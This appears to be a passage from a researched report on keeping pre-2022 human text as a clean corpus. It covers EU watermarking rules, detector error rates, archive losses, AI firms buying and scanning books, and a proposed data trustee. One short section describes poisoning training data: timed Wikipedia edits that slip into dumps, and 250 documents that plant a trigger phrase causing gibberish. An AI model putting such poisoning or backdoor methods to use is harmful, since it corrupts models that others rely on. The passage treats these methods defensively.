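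A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that accepted the code's section on marking. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and show that their own methods are adequate. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

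The code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), from the law firm Paul, Weiss, explains that one technique is enough for free-form text because it cannot carry metadata. Text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words, doesn't need a watermark either. Most of what chatbots write for the web will therefore carry only a watermark, and many product reviews and forum comments will carry no mark.

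Two of the code's other provisions could help people who build corpora. Signatories must give researchers free access to their detection tools, and by 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that nobody has to check a page with each company's detector in turn. But they need not offer a way to recognise text after someone has removed its marks, because the available methods are not mature enough, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

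Even perfect compliance would leave a lot of machine-written text unmarked. In its guidelines on the law, the European Commission (2026) exempts source code, grammar correction and machine translation. The translation exemption is a serious gap for languages in which much of the web is already machine-translated. Companies also don't have to mark text generated before 2 August 2026, so more than three and a half years of chatbot prose will stay unmarked. The rules will probably help most with text whose publishers never tried to hide its origin.

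### Filtering with a detector

For everything else, a corpus builder can run a detector on each document and remove the ones it flags. Let $p$ be the machine-written share before filtering, $s$ the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false-positive rate. The machine-written share of the remaining documents is

$$r = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 per cent of a crawl is machine-written as of August 2026. In 1,000 pages from such a crawl, a detector with 90 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would remove 216 of the 240 machine-written pages and about 8 of the 760 human ones. Of the 776 pages left, 24 would be machine-written, or about 3 per cent.

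The result depends heavily on which model wrote the text. The table repeats the calculation with error rates from Visokay and colleagues for Open Pangram on English web pages, and from Nakajima and Mizuno for a commercial version of Pangram on scientific abstracts. The last two rows assume that one model wrote all the machine text.

| Detector and text | Machine pages left | Human pages lost | Machine share after filtering |
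|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 24 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Open Pangram, English web pages | 66 | 34 | 8.3% |
| Commercial Pangram, GPT-5 | 16 | under 1 | 2.0% |
| Commercial Pangram, Muse-Glimmer | 191 | under 1 | 20.1% |

The false-positive rate has little effect on how clean the filtered corpus is, but it determines how much human writing the filter removes. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector would need a sensitivity of about 97 per cent to bring contamination below 1 per cent. Running the same detector again would change nothing, and a different detector would help only if it caught machine-written pages that the first one missed.

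In a crawl of two billion pages, the first detector in the table would wrongly remove about 15 million human pages. Detectors make these mistakes more often with some writers than with others. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers and found that the detectors flagged 61 per cent on average, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes overall, but their error rate can still be high for a small group. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10.5 per cent of the pages by a group who write one page in twenty, and 0.5 per cent of everyone else's. The overall rate is still 1 per cent, but more than half of the wrongly removed pages are by that group.

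Nakajima and Mizuno note that professional editing can also change how often a detector flags a person's writing. In 2026, one leading computer science conference used a detector to reject 178 submissions to one of its tracks without review, 18.4 per cent of the total. Any authors wrongly flagged there at least knew that their papers had been rejected, whereas a blogger never finds out that a filter has wrongly dropped their page from a training corpus.

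Detectors also miss more machine text in some fields than in others. The commercial version of Pangram classified 45 per cent of the rewritten abstracts in the health sciences as fully human, compared with 27 per cent in the social sciences. A filtered collection of recent papers could therefore contain more machine writing in medicine than in sociology even if researchers in both fields used chatbots equally.

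A detector's measured sensitivity may not hold for new models, but differences in vocabulary can help predict when it won't. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, the more two models differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one model's text did on the other's, with a rank correlation of −0.85. A corpus builder can measure this difference from a sample of a new model's output to decide whether to retest her detector.

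Vendors also retire commercial detectors. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version that Nakajima and Mizuno had tested, shortly after they finished using it. Anyone who had filtered a corpus with that version could no longer repeat the process. Storing flagged documents separately, with their scores and the detector's version, is safer than deleting them because curators can correct mistakes when a better detector becomes available.

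### Testing a corpus as a whole

A developer offered an undocumented collection may want to know whether it is badly contaminated before judging individual pages. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) propose a test that compares the whole collection with a sample known to predate generative AI.

It uses three statistics. These are the variety of the vocabulary, how steeply phrase frequencies fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models differ in how predictable they find each document. Machine-written text tends to have a narrower vocabulary and fewer rare phrases, and the models tend to agree more about it. Let $f$ be the list of the three values for the collection, $\mu$ their averages in the old sample, and $\Sigma$ a table of how they vary together in that sample. The score is

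$$s = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

The score measures how much a collection differs from the old text, adjusted for ordinary variation. A collection can score high just because its genre is unusual, so the old sample has to be from the same genre. Contracts, for instance, are repetitive no matter who writes them. Preserved text can also supply this sample, which needn't be large.

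So far the evidence for the method is slight. In the main test, Myakala's team built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from a few handwritten sentences and repetitive templates. The score ranked them by contamination with a correlation of 0.93, but vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.97. The researchers point out that crude templates make vocabulary an easy clue, which would be missing from a fluent chatbot's text.

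Calibration made a large difference to the rate of false positives. A simple threshold meant to flag 5 per cent of clean text flagged 21 per cent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. When the researchers set the threshold using a separate pool of 100 clean documents, the rates for all six genres tested were between 4 and 7 per cent. Most of the clean samples came from templates, though, so the result may not hold for real contracts or medical notes.

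Removing the suspicious parts of a collection can also remove facts that a model would otherwise learn. The researchers mixed eight invented facts into a small contaminated corpus, removed the highest-scoring parts, and trained a model on the rest. Contamination had not stopped the model from learning the facts, so removal had little to improve. Removing three quarters of the corpus deleted some of the facts, and the model's recall dropped. The test is also slow. Running its three models on a single processor core takes between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens, though using them only in doubtful cases saves about 62 per cent of that time. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a real web crawl.

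### Human writing made after 2022

Someone who needs recent human text can also commission it. The best evidence of human authorship comes from supervising people as they write in a room without phones or an internet connection. This is affordable on a small scale. If a writer produces 500 words an hour and costs $25 an hour, including supervision, a million words cost $50,000. A million words is the size of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English that linguists built in the 1960s and still use. At the same rate, matching the Harvard books would cost roughly $9 billion.

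Supervised writing also covers a narrow range. People in an examination room answer prompts in an hour or two, and they know that somebody will read the result. They don't write wills, love letters or arguments that continue for years.

Paying people to write at home is cheaper and gives them more freedom, but it also gives them a reason to use a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. From keystroke records and a detector, they estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. In a later experiment, about 30 per cent of workers who were given no instructions about using a model did so. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Workers who were asked not to use a model also included fewer of the important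 keywords in their summaries, so an employer who judges work by its quality may reward those who used one anyway.

Keystroke records can strengthen the evidence that a person wrote a text, since someone composing usually pauses, deletes and goes back. But a worker can retype a chatbot's answer, and a program can imitate the pauses. The records also reveal a lot about the writer, so volunteers may reasonably refuse to provide them.

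Attestation relies on the author's word. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began a "Human Authored" certification, which lets authors put a registered mark on books they declare to be their own work. They may still use spelling and grammar software. A declaration costs almost nothing and puts the author's reputation at stake, so it is stronger evidence from a novelist with a career to lose than from an anonymous worker paid by the page. It is probably most useful when combined with random checks, such as asking an author for drafts or talking to her about the text.

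None of these methods recovers the language as it was before chatbots. Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed recordings of academic talks on YouTube and found in 2024 that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have read from scripts written with a chatbot's help, but others have probably picked the words up. Text written in a sealed room in 2026 can therefore be entirely human and still be a poor baseline for the English of 2020. It would be an excellent record of how people write in 2026, which no old corpus can provide.

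### Where assisted writing belongs

Much recent writing is partly human and partly machine-written. Under the European Commission's guidelines on marking, a company need not mark text if it only corrects grammar or makes small stylistic changes, but must mark it if it summarises the text or rewrites it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning. Human text with generated passages mixed in counts as synthetic. These distinctions are sensible for a law about deception, but they don't suit every use of a corpus.

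For training, a person's account of her own illness probably keeps most of its value after a chatbot has corrected the spelling, since the facts and the order of events are still hers. A linguist studying punctuation should exclude the same text. Someone studying public opinion might even accept a complete rewrite if the author read it and agreed with it. Machine translation needs no mark under the European rules and may preserve an author's argument well, but it is useless as evidence of how people write in the target language.

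A single label of "human" or "AI" forces every user of a corpus to accept one person's decision. A better record would list the AI help the author had, such as spelling correction, translation, rewriting or a first draft, and let each user choose which texts to accept. Authors often won't remember or won't say, so the record also needs an "unknown" category, which would have to include most text published since 2022.

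### Records that travel with the data

Evidence about a document is useful only if it stays with the document. Since 2018, researchers led by Timnit Gebru have urged dataset creators to publish a "datasheet" describing why and how they collected their data. Because a datasheet covers a whole collection, a reference corpus also needs a provenance record for each document. That record should include the document's source, its date and the evidence for that date, a hash of the original file, any known use of AI, and every later change, including corrections to scanned text.

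Most existing datasets fall well short of this. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Shayne Longpre, has traced the origins of widely used training datasets by hand. Its 2023 audit covered more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 per cent had no licence information, and more than half of the licences given were wrong. A second audit, in 2024, examined about 14,000 web domains behind three large training corpora, mainly to see which sites had withdrawn consent to crawling.

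A third audit, published later in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets in 608 languages. Under a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but more than 80 per cent of the content across the datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. The record of those restrictions was lost somewhere between the source and the finished dataset. These figures concern licences, not authorship, but a note that a chatbot wrote a document can be lost in the same way, and nobody has a legal claim if it is.

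Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers must name the large public datasets they used, give the period in which they crawled the web, and describe any synthetic data, including the models that generated it. They must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

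The summary can show that a developer crawled the web until March 2026, and so almost certainly collected machine-written pages, but not how many of those pages reached the model. The template's size categories are too broad for that, since the middle one for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Its section on synthetic data covers text that the developer generated for training, so chatbot prose that the developer unknowingly crawled appears only as web data.

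## The collections that exist and what threatens them

Nobody has built a large reference corpus of pre-ChatGPT text for the uses that preservation advocates have in mind. People built the few existing large collections for other reasons, such as keeping old web pages readable, sharing books whose copyright had expired, or giving developers text they could legally use.

### The main holdings

| Collection | Size and format | Dates | Languages | Terms |
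|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, before 2023 | About 200 billion page captures, as raw pages and plain text | 2008–2022 | Over 100, nearly half English | Free to download, but page owners keep their copyright |
| Internet Archive | A trillion web captures, tens of millions of books and other texts | Web from 1996, still growing | Most written languages | Free to read, but no general bulk download of web captures |
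| Wikipedia dump | 6.5 million English articles, as database files | August 2022 | Over 300 editions | Free to reuse with credit, under the same licence |
| Project Gutenberg | Over 75,000 books, as proofread text | Mostly before 1930 | Mostly English | Mostly out of copyright in the United States |
| Software Heritage | Over 20 billion source-code files | Still growing | Programming languages | Varies by project |
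| Arctic Code Vault | 21 terabytes of code, on film | February 2020 | Programming languages | Long-term storage, not everyday use |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 983,004 scanned volumes, 242 billion tokens | Mostly 19th and 20th centuries | Over 250 | Non-commercial use at first release |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens of text and code | Several centuries, up to 2024 | Many, under half English | Public domain or open licence |
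| Common Pile | 8 terabytes of text and code | Up to about 2025 | Mostly English | Public domain or open licence |

None of these is a reference corpus in the linguists' sense, unlike the British National Corpus. Its compilers chose 100 million words of British English to represent different kinds of writing and speech, documented each sample, and closed the collection in 1994. But 100 million words is a tiny fraction of the text needed to train a large model.

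Among the larger collections, the Arctic Code Vault and Institutional Books come closest to being reference corpora, because both are fixed and documented. For the Arctic Code Vault, GitHub, which hosts software projects, copied its active public projects on 2 February 2020, wrote the copy onto film and stored it in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The film should last for centuries and would be very hard to alter unnoticed, but anyone who wanted to train a model on it would first have to scan the reels.

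An earlier cutoff than November 2022 is better for code. GitHub released a preview of Copilot, its AI programming assistant, in June 2021, so programmers were publishing machine-written code well before ChatGPT appeared. Software Heritage, a French-led archive of public code, stores each project's revision history, so a curator can extract a version from before Copilot. Where possible, the curator should rely on the date the archive visited the project, since programmers can put any date on their own revisions.

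Common Corpus and the Common Pile select text by licence and include documents from after 2022. Common Corpus also contains tens of billions of tokens of sentences that software assembled from the Wikidata database. A curator could extract an older subset from either collection, but only from documents with reliable dates.

The Wikipedia dump is the easiest to replace. Wikimedia also publishes the full revision history of every article, so someone who lost the August 2022 dump could rebuild most of it from a later history file. Articles that administrators have deleted since then would be missing.

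### Is there enough text to train on?

A developer can train on the same text more than once, so a corpus is worth more than its number of distinct tokens. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how much more in 2023, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and that further passes added less and less. If a corpus has $U$ distinct tokens and a developer makes $k$ passes over it, their formula gives its worth in new tokens as approximately

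$$D = U\left[1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-(k-1)/15.4}\right)\right]$$

Training on a corpus for four passes is equivalent to training once on 3.7 times as much unique data. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.6 times as much, and the limit is 16.4 times, however many passes are made.

The number of distinct, usable tokens is harder to determine. The DCLM dataset contains the 3.8 trillion tokens left after filtering 240 trillion from Common Crawl's pre-2023 snapshots, which include many captures of the same pages. NVIDIA researchers later found that only about 1 trillion of those 3.8 trillion were distinct. Using a looser filter, they kept 4.4 trillion distinct tokens of original English text from crawls up to July 2024, perhaps 4 trillion of them from before 2023.

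Other languages might add 5 trillion tokens, judging by Hugging Face's FineWeb2 dataset, which has about 3 trillion words. Common Corpus would add at most 2 trillion and public code about 1 trillion. That brings the total to 12 trillion. This is probably somewhat too high, because the collections overlap and some run past 2022.

| Pre-2023 text | Distinct tokens | Worth after 4 passes | Worth after 16 passes |
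|---|---|---|---|
| English web, strict filter | 1 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 11 trillion |
| English web, looser filter | 4 trillion | 15 trillion | 42 trillion |
| All languages, books, documents and code | 12 trillion | 45 trillion | 127 trillion |

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, some of them synthetic. Old text from the English web alone could supply a run as large as Llama 3's. It could supply one as large as Qwen3's if the developer used almost all the old text available and repeated it. The leading American companies don't publish their figures, and their runs in 2026 may well be larger. Sixteen passes over all the old text would provide the equivalent of 127 trillion tokens, but the developer would have to process 192 trillion. The formula behind this estimate may not hold for models far larger than those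 used to derive it.

Estimates of the total stock of human text are much higher. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Their figure is higher partly because it covers the whole indexed web, including pages that no open archive has captured.

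Private collections also hold a lot of old text. Google said in 2019 that it had scanned more than 40 million books. If those books are as long on average as Harvard's, they contain about 10 trillion tokens, enough to nearly double the open total.

The supply of text is ample for testing and measurement, which need far less than training does. The shortage affects only training, mainly at the largest scale.

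### What the old text leaves out

Common Crawl's language shares have little to do with how many people speak each language. Hindi has roughly 600 million speakers but accounts for about 0.2 per cent of pages, and English pages outnumber Hindi ones by about 200 to one. For smaller languages, even the labels are unreliable. In 2022, Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from 205 corpora, each supposedly in a single language, and found that at least 15 contained no usable text. Several collections that nominally cover hundreds of languages are therefore thin or wrong in the languages whose text would be hard to replace.

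Ordinary speech is almost entirely missing. Mehl and colleagues found in 2007 that American and Mexican students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If that rate were typical, the world's six billion or so adults would say more in two days than the 240 trillion tokens in Common Crawl's old snapshots. The British National Corpus has 10 million words of speech, and the Common Pile includes transcripts of online videos, but people speak differently on camera than in private conversation.

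Public collections of private writing are understandably scarce. The best-known collection of office email has about half a million messages from Enron, a Texan energy company that collapsed in 2001. An American regulator released them during an investigation, and researchers still use them because other companies don't publish theirs. A linguist studying whether chatbots have changed office email would have a baseline from only one company, two decades earlier.

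A fixed collection also becomes outdated. A corpus that closes at the end of 2022 contains nothing about the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, or about Twitter under its new name. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* showed that models also predict web text less well the further it lies past their training year, so the disadvantage of using a frozen corpus would grow every year even if the web contained no AI-generated text.

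Adding new documents would keep a training corpus current but spoil it as a standard, because a change in a measurement could then come from the documents instead of the thing measured. Curators can avoid this by publishing a new volume each year and leaving the earlier ones unchanged. A corpus doesn't need updating if it is used to measure how English changed after 2022, because the 2022 baseline is supposed to stay fixed.

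### How collections lose text

Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 per cent of the web pages it sampled from 2013 were no longer accessible on the live web a decade later. Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, so copies of those pages survive. Pages that no crawler had visited could not appear in the sample, and when one goes offline there may be no copy left.

Copyright complaints can remove text from the archives too. The Pile, a documented 2020 training corpus from the research group EleutherAI, would have made a good reference corpus. It included Books3, nearly 200,000 books taken from a pirate site. In August 2023 the site hosting Books3 took it down after a complaint from a Danish rights group. The complaint was reasonable, but researchers who want to repeat an experiment on the original Pile can no longer get all of it from an official source.

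Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2025 that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, although its content files appeared not to have changed since 2016. Its director, Rich Skrenta, said that nobody can delete anything from the file format. Common Crawl denied misleading anyone. Researchers want the files in a reference corpus to stay the same, but publishers with valid complaints want their articles removed. A curator can partly satisfy both by storing a hash for each document and publishing a list of removals, so that users can see what has been removed.

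Many sites have also begun to block archivists. The Data Provenance Initiative's 2024 audit found that in one year, sites had closed off about 5 per cent of all the tokens in C4, a widely used web corpus, and 28 per cent of those from its most important, actively maintained sources. Reddit began blocking the Internet Archive from most of its pages in August 2025, saying that AI companies had been taking Reddit's content from the archive. The New York Times followed later that year. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, counted 241 news sites that barred at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers. About 87 per cent of them belonged to one company, USA Today Co.

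Most of these blocks affect only new captures, so existing captures remain. The blocks will make it harder to assemble a dated record of 2025 or 2026 than of 2015. This matters because professional news reporting is among the recent text most likely to have a human author. However, the Internet Archive has long hidden existing captures when a site's owner asks, which makes them unusable as evidence.

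Text is cheap to store. The 240 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl take up 370 terabytes when compressed. At $20 a terabyte, the disks for one copy would cost about $7,400. The whole Internet Archive holds over 100 petabytes, and the disks for a copy would cost about $2 million at the same price. Staff, bandwidth and lawyers cost far more. For its first 15 years, Common Crawl depended almost entirely on the family foundation of its founder, Gil Elbaz, until OpenAI and Anthropic each gave it $250,000 in 2023. An archive with so few donors can lose much of its income if one of them stops giving.

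### Tampering and the value of copies

An attacker could also change a collection without anyone noticing. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 how this might work on Wikipedia. Wikimedia produces its dumps on a predictable schedule, so someone can insert false text shortly before the software copies an article. Volunteers may reverse the edit within minutes, but the false text stays in the dump. The researchers estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of articles in the dump this way. A curator can check an old dump against the revision history and drop any change that editors soon reversed.

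Small amounts of hostile text in training data can change how a model behaves. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute made models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase by adding only 250 documents to their training data. The Wikipedia method could easily insert that many.

Checksums, which are published hashes of the files, reveal any change made after a collection closes, but repairing a file requires another copy. Suppose each copy has a 5 per cent chance of loss in any year. A single copy has a 92 per cent chance of being lost within 50 years. If an archive keeps three copies and replaces any lost ones at the end of each year, the chance of losing all three within 50 years is about 0.6 per cent.

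The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and often they don't. Three copies with one cloud company can disappear in the same billing dispute, and three archives in one country can receive the same court order. Attacks are another threat. Criminals broke into the British Library's systems in October 2023, and the public lost access to the UK Web Archive for more than a year. A year after that break-in, attackers stole the details of 31 million Internet Archive accounts and forced the site offline for days. Neither attack is known to have altered the collections.

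### The book orders of 2026

Printed books are another source of dated human text, much of which has never been online. In 2026 second-hand booksellers in several countries reported bulk orders unlike any they had seen. Dow Jones' *AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind* describes a Brooklyn seller, James Payne, who roughly doubled his revenue by selling titles such as "Marriage Litigation in Medieval England". The buyers used names like Red Sparrow Project and Blue Finch Project, ordered dozens or hundreds of books on unrelated subjects, and never haggled. The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026) reports a single order for 5,000 titles, and orders in Berlin worth between €10,000 and €50,000.

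There is little doubt that the orders were placed. According to TechSpot, a manager at the online marketplace Alibris confirmed on its forum that "a couple of new bulk buyers" were responsible for many of them. The buyers' identities and the fate of the books are known in only a few cases.

Anthropic's earlier programme is the best documented. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* records that the company bought books, tore off the bindings, scanned every page and stored the files in a central library that it meant to keep "forever". Internal papers called this Project Panama. *Inside an AI Start-Up’s Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces part of a Washington Post account of those papers. Anthropic began expanding the project in early 2024, spent tens of millions of dollars within about a year, and bought millions of books,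 often in batches of tens of thousands. Its suppliers included the large second-hand dealers Better World Books and World of Books. Employees also discussed approaching libraries, but it is unclear whether anything came of that.

The evidence on Amazon comes from 404 Media, which hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books that a seller had received through the marketplace Biblio. Maiberg's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (2026) follows the order from California to a distribution company's warehouse in Wisconsin, where it stayed about two weeks, and then to an Amazon site in Las Vegas. Workers there said they cut off bindings and scanned the pages. Amazon did not dispute this and said it buys books to "help develop and improve the products and services our customers use", which is consistent with AI training but doesn't mention it.

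One of the workers gave more detail in a later interview, published as *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (2026). Staff threw the loose pages into large boxes, where they were too mixed up for anyone to reassemble a book. Some stock was new and still sealed, including whole pallets of Japanese books. Other books looked like library discards. There were also many books from the University of London and some papers presented to the British Parliament. The account comes from one anonymous worker who had to infer what the scanning was for, but it agrees with the tracker and with what other employees had written online.

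Other tracked shipments have not been traced to a named AI company. A seller in the Pacific Northwest told the Wall Street Journal that she had put trackers in two more shipments. One went to an industrial complex in Illinois, at an address matching that of a company with a large book-scanning business. The other went to a crossroads in Las Vegas near at least two Amazon sites, and then to Mexicali, Mexico, where the map shows a recycled-paper factory. A book that had been cut up and scanned could plausibly end up there, but the seller couldn't determine the exact address.

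Pieter de Vries, a Dutch antiquarian bookseller, showed Fortune an email from a company called 2077AI asking for quotes on 3,001 titles and the cost of shipping them to China. The email never mentioned AI, according to *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’* (Sataua, 2026). De Vries and several colleagues who received the same request ignored it. Zoom Books, a Canadian company that reports from Germany and Switzerland had connected with bulk orders, said the purchases were part of its usual recycling and trading.

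The American distributor Ingram gave the suspicion some support in January, when it warned publishers that AI companies were "increasingly purchasing physical books", potentially to scan them for training. In the letter, printed by Publishers Weekly (2026), Ingram offered publishers a way to opt out but admitted that it might not always know a buyer's purpose. Ingram sells in bulk to many kinds of customer, so it is in a better position than a single shop to notice a trend, but it did not name any of the companies.

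ISBNdb's withdrawn advertisement is much weaker evidence. The company offered to find between 1,000 and a million books per order for AI developers, under strict secrecy. According to The Next Web's *AI firms are buying up old books*, it promoted books printed before 2022 as free of both chatbot prose and the text that authors may now plant online to damage models. The article treats the service as a working business, but 404 Media reported that ISBNdb later denied the service had ever existed.

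A New York Times report of 3 December covered more sellers, but the buyers were often unidentified, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026), a summary produced with AI tools. Jessica DuPont, who runs Half Moon Books in New York State, saw her online orders rise from about three a day to dozens. She and other sellers suspected that AI companies were behind them. Their theory is reasonable, given what Anthropic and Amazon have done. But The Atlantic's *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (2026) pointed out in August that nobody knows how many of the orders come from AI companies, or how many of the books are destroyed.

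It is also doubtful that the buyers mainly want text free of machine writing. Hyland (2026), in *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine*, observes that many of the titles predate ChatGPT, but so do most second-hand books. The list from 2077AI consisted mostly of academic books from 2020 and 2021, and Amazon's warehouse received new ones. Sellers also noticed that the buyers strongly preferred books with an ISBN, the number that has identified editions since about 1970. A bookseller quoted by FlowingData thought AI companies were working through the whole list of ISBNs. That would make sense for a company that wants every text it doesn't yet have, but one that only wanted prose certain to be human would have just as much reason to buy books from 1950, before ISBNs existed.

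### What a scan keeps and what it removes

In destructive scanning, a machine slices off a book's spine and the loose pages are fed through a scanner. Anthropic scanned 80 to 120 pages a minute this way, according to Hyland. Non-destructive scanning, in which someone turns the pages, is slower and costs more. Google digitised tens of millions of library books without cutting them up. Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had helped create that project, to run Project Panama.

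The text usually survives the process, but in a private file. Publishers Weekly reported that Anthropic kept its scans even when it had decided not to train on them. Anyone could have bought the printed book, lent it, or given it to a library before the sale, but now only the company can read that copy, and it can delete the file at any time. Keeping the scans private also helped make the practice lawful, since an American judge accepted it partly because each scan replaced a printed book and the company did not distribute it.

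For most books, pulping one copy after scanning it hardly matters. Many libraries have a 2012 guide to Texas civil procedure, so the text remains publicly available. The loss grows as copies become scarce. If five copies of a local history are for sale and four companies want the text, each company buys and pulps its own copy because they don't share scans. That leaves one copy on the market. If it is later recycled and no library has the book, the text exists only on the four companies' servers.

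People outside the company also lose evidence of the text's date. The company's scan proves little to anyone who can't compare it with the paper copy, because the company could alter or mislabel it undetected.

However, many of the books had no other buyer. Mike Floreani, a Texas dealer, called the titles he sold dead stock and had considered taking some to a recycling centre. In *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI*, Brown, a dealer in Oregon, quotes a colleague who said that 80 per cent of the books they sold to bulk buyers had been listed online for 15 or 20 years and were almost certainly headed for donation or the rubbish. If a book would otherwise have been thrown away, a private scan at least preserves the text of a copy that would have been lost anyway.

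An Anthropic spokesperson said that "none of our data acquisition programs buy and destroy rare or antiquarian books". This is credible as far as it goes, since the company's lawyers defined a book in the court case as a work with an ISBN, which excludes nearly everything from before 1970. But a recent book can be scarce without being antiquarian. The four books that Brown believes he sold to AI companies, for $439 in all, included a 1975 checklist of the languages of Irian Jaya, in Indonesian New Guinea, and a 1981 catalogue of theses on Austronesian and other Pacific languages. He doesn't know for certain what became of them. Books like these are valuable to developers because they cover languages that barely appear in web crawls, and losing them would harm the public for the same reason.

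Some sellers have tried to protect scarce titles themselves. Brown reports that several cancelled orders for books they considered too rare or important, and that one who refused altogether had his marketplace rating cut heavily. The head of the Antiquarian Booksellers Association of America told Washingtonian (2026) that there is no precedent for booksellers monitoring their buyers. Buyers are better placed to check for scarcity. Amazon's workers already scan each barcode to remove duplicates, and Amazon could look up the same number in library catalogues before anyone cuts the spine.

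## Who curates the collections and who gets access

When a company scans a book and pulps it, only that company decides who may read the scan. Burden and colleagues, lawyers and AI researchers at Cambridge and several German universities, worry about this kind of control over human text in general. They argue that later competitors may never be able to buy the kind of data that companies gathered before 2022.

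### The incumbents' advantage

A new AI company can buy chips and electricity and hire engineers, but it can't crawl the web of 2019. If it starts crawling now, it gets a mix of human and machine writing, with no dependable way to separate them. Companies that handled email, messages or spelling corrections before 2022 have large stores of human text that were never public. Burden and colleagues expect the companies that already have clean text to dominate if it proves essential.

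They describe a similar advantage in human feedback. After pretraining, developers ask people to compare a model's answers and train it to produce more of the kind those people prefer. A newcomer has to pay for these comparisons, whereas OpenAI can ask its users. A better model then attracts more users, who provide more feedback.

The argument about old text is weak for the public web, because anyone can download Common Crawl's older snapshots and store the text cheaply. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China and Mistral in France all started in 2023, after the supposed deadline. By January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. This success shows that a company could catch up without having collected the old text itself. It doesn't show that clean text is unnecessary, because these companies could use the old crawls too. Most experiments in which synthetic data improved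 a model also started from public crawls.

The argument is stronger for private collections, such as Google's scanned books. Old private messages are a more doubtful asset, because European data protection law limits their reuse for purposes the writers didn't expect, and a model trained on them might repeat somebody's secrets.

Conversations with chatbots may be worth more than either, because they supply new human writing. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and several universities reported that people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At an assumed 30 tokens each, that is about 27 trillion tokens a year, more than Meta used to train Llama 3. Many of those messages are repetitive, pasted from elsewhere, or off limits because the user opted out. Still, no newcomer has a comparable supply, and sharing text from before 2022 would not give it one. To address this, Burden and colleagues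 separately propose requiring popular AI platforms to offer competitors' models alongside their own, much as Amazon lets other traders sell on its site, so that competitors could collect their own feedback.

### How the data trustee would work

The trustee would store surviving old text and keep adding new human writing. The law would require holders of large uncontaminated datasets to provide access in return for compensation based on reasonable costs, not on what a monopolist could charge. Public authorities could also build datasets, and smaller companies could offer theirs voluntarily.

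Anyone who can show a need could apply for access, and newcomers would have a particularly strong claim. Burden and colleagues want access points in several regions and precautions against using the data for large-scale harm. They don't specify who would judge an applicant's need or intentions, although those decisions would give the trustee much of its power.

Each time a developer trained on the data, it would pay a royalty into a global fund. The royalty would depend on how important the training was to a commercial product, and non-commercial researchers might pay nothing. The fund would cover the trustee's costs and pass some of the rest to the datasets' main contributors. One model for this is the "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms on which companies license patents that a technical standard requires. Another is the set of treaties under which users of genetic resources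 share the benefits with the countries that supplied them.

The treaty on crop genetics, which Burden and colleagues cite, is a discouraging precedent for raising money. It took effect in 2004, but the first compulsory payment from a seed company, about $119,000, came only in 2018. Breeders could often find material elsewhere or avoid the conditions that triggered payment. AI developers could likewise avoid the trustee's fees for web text by downloading Common Crawl. Even a successful fund would pay individual writers very little. If it distributed $1 billion a year evenly across 12 trillion tokens, a 1,000-token blog post would earn its writer about 8 cents a year.

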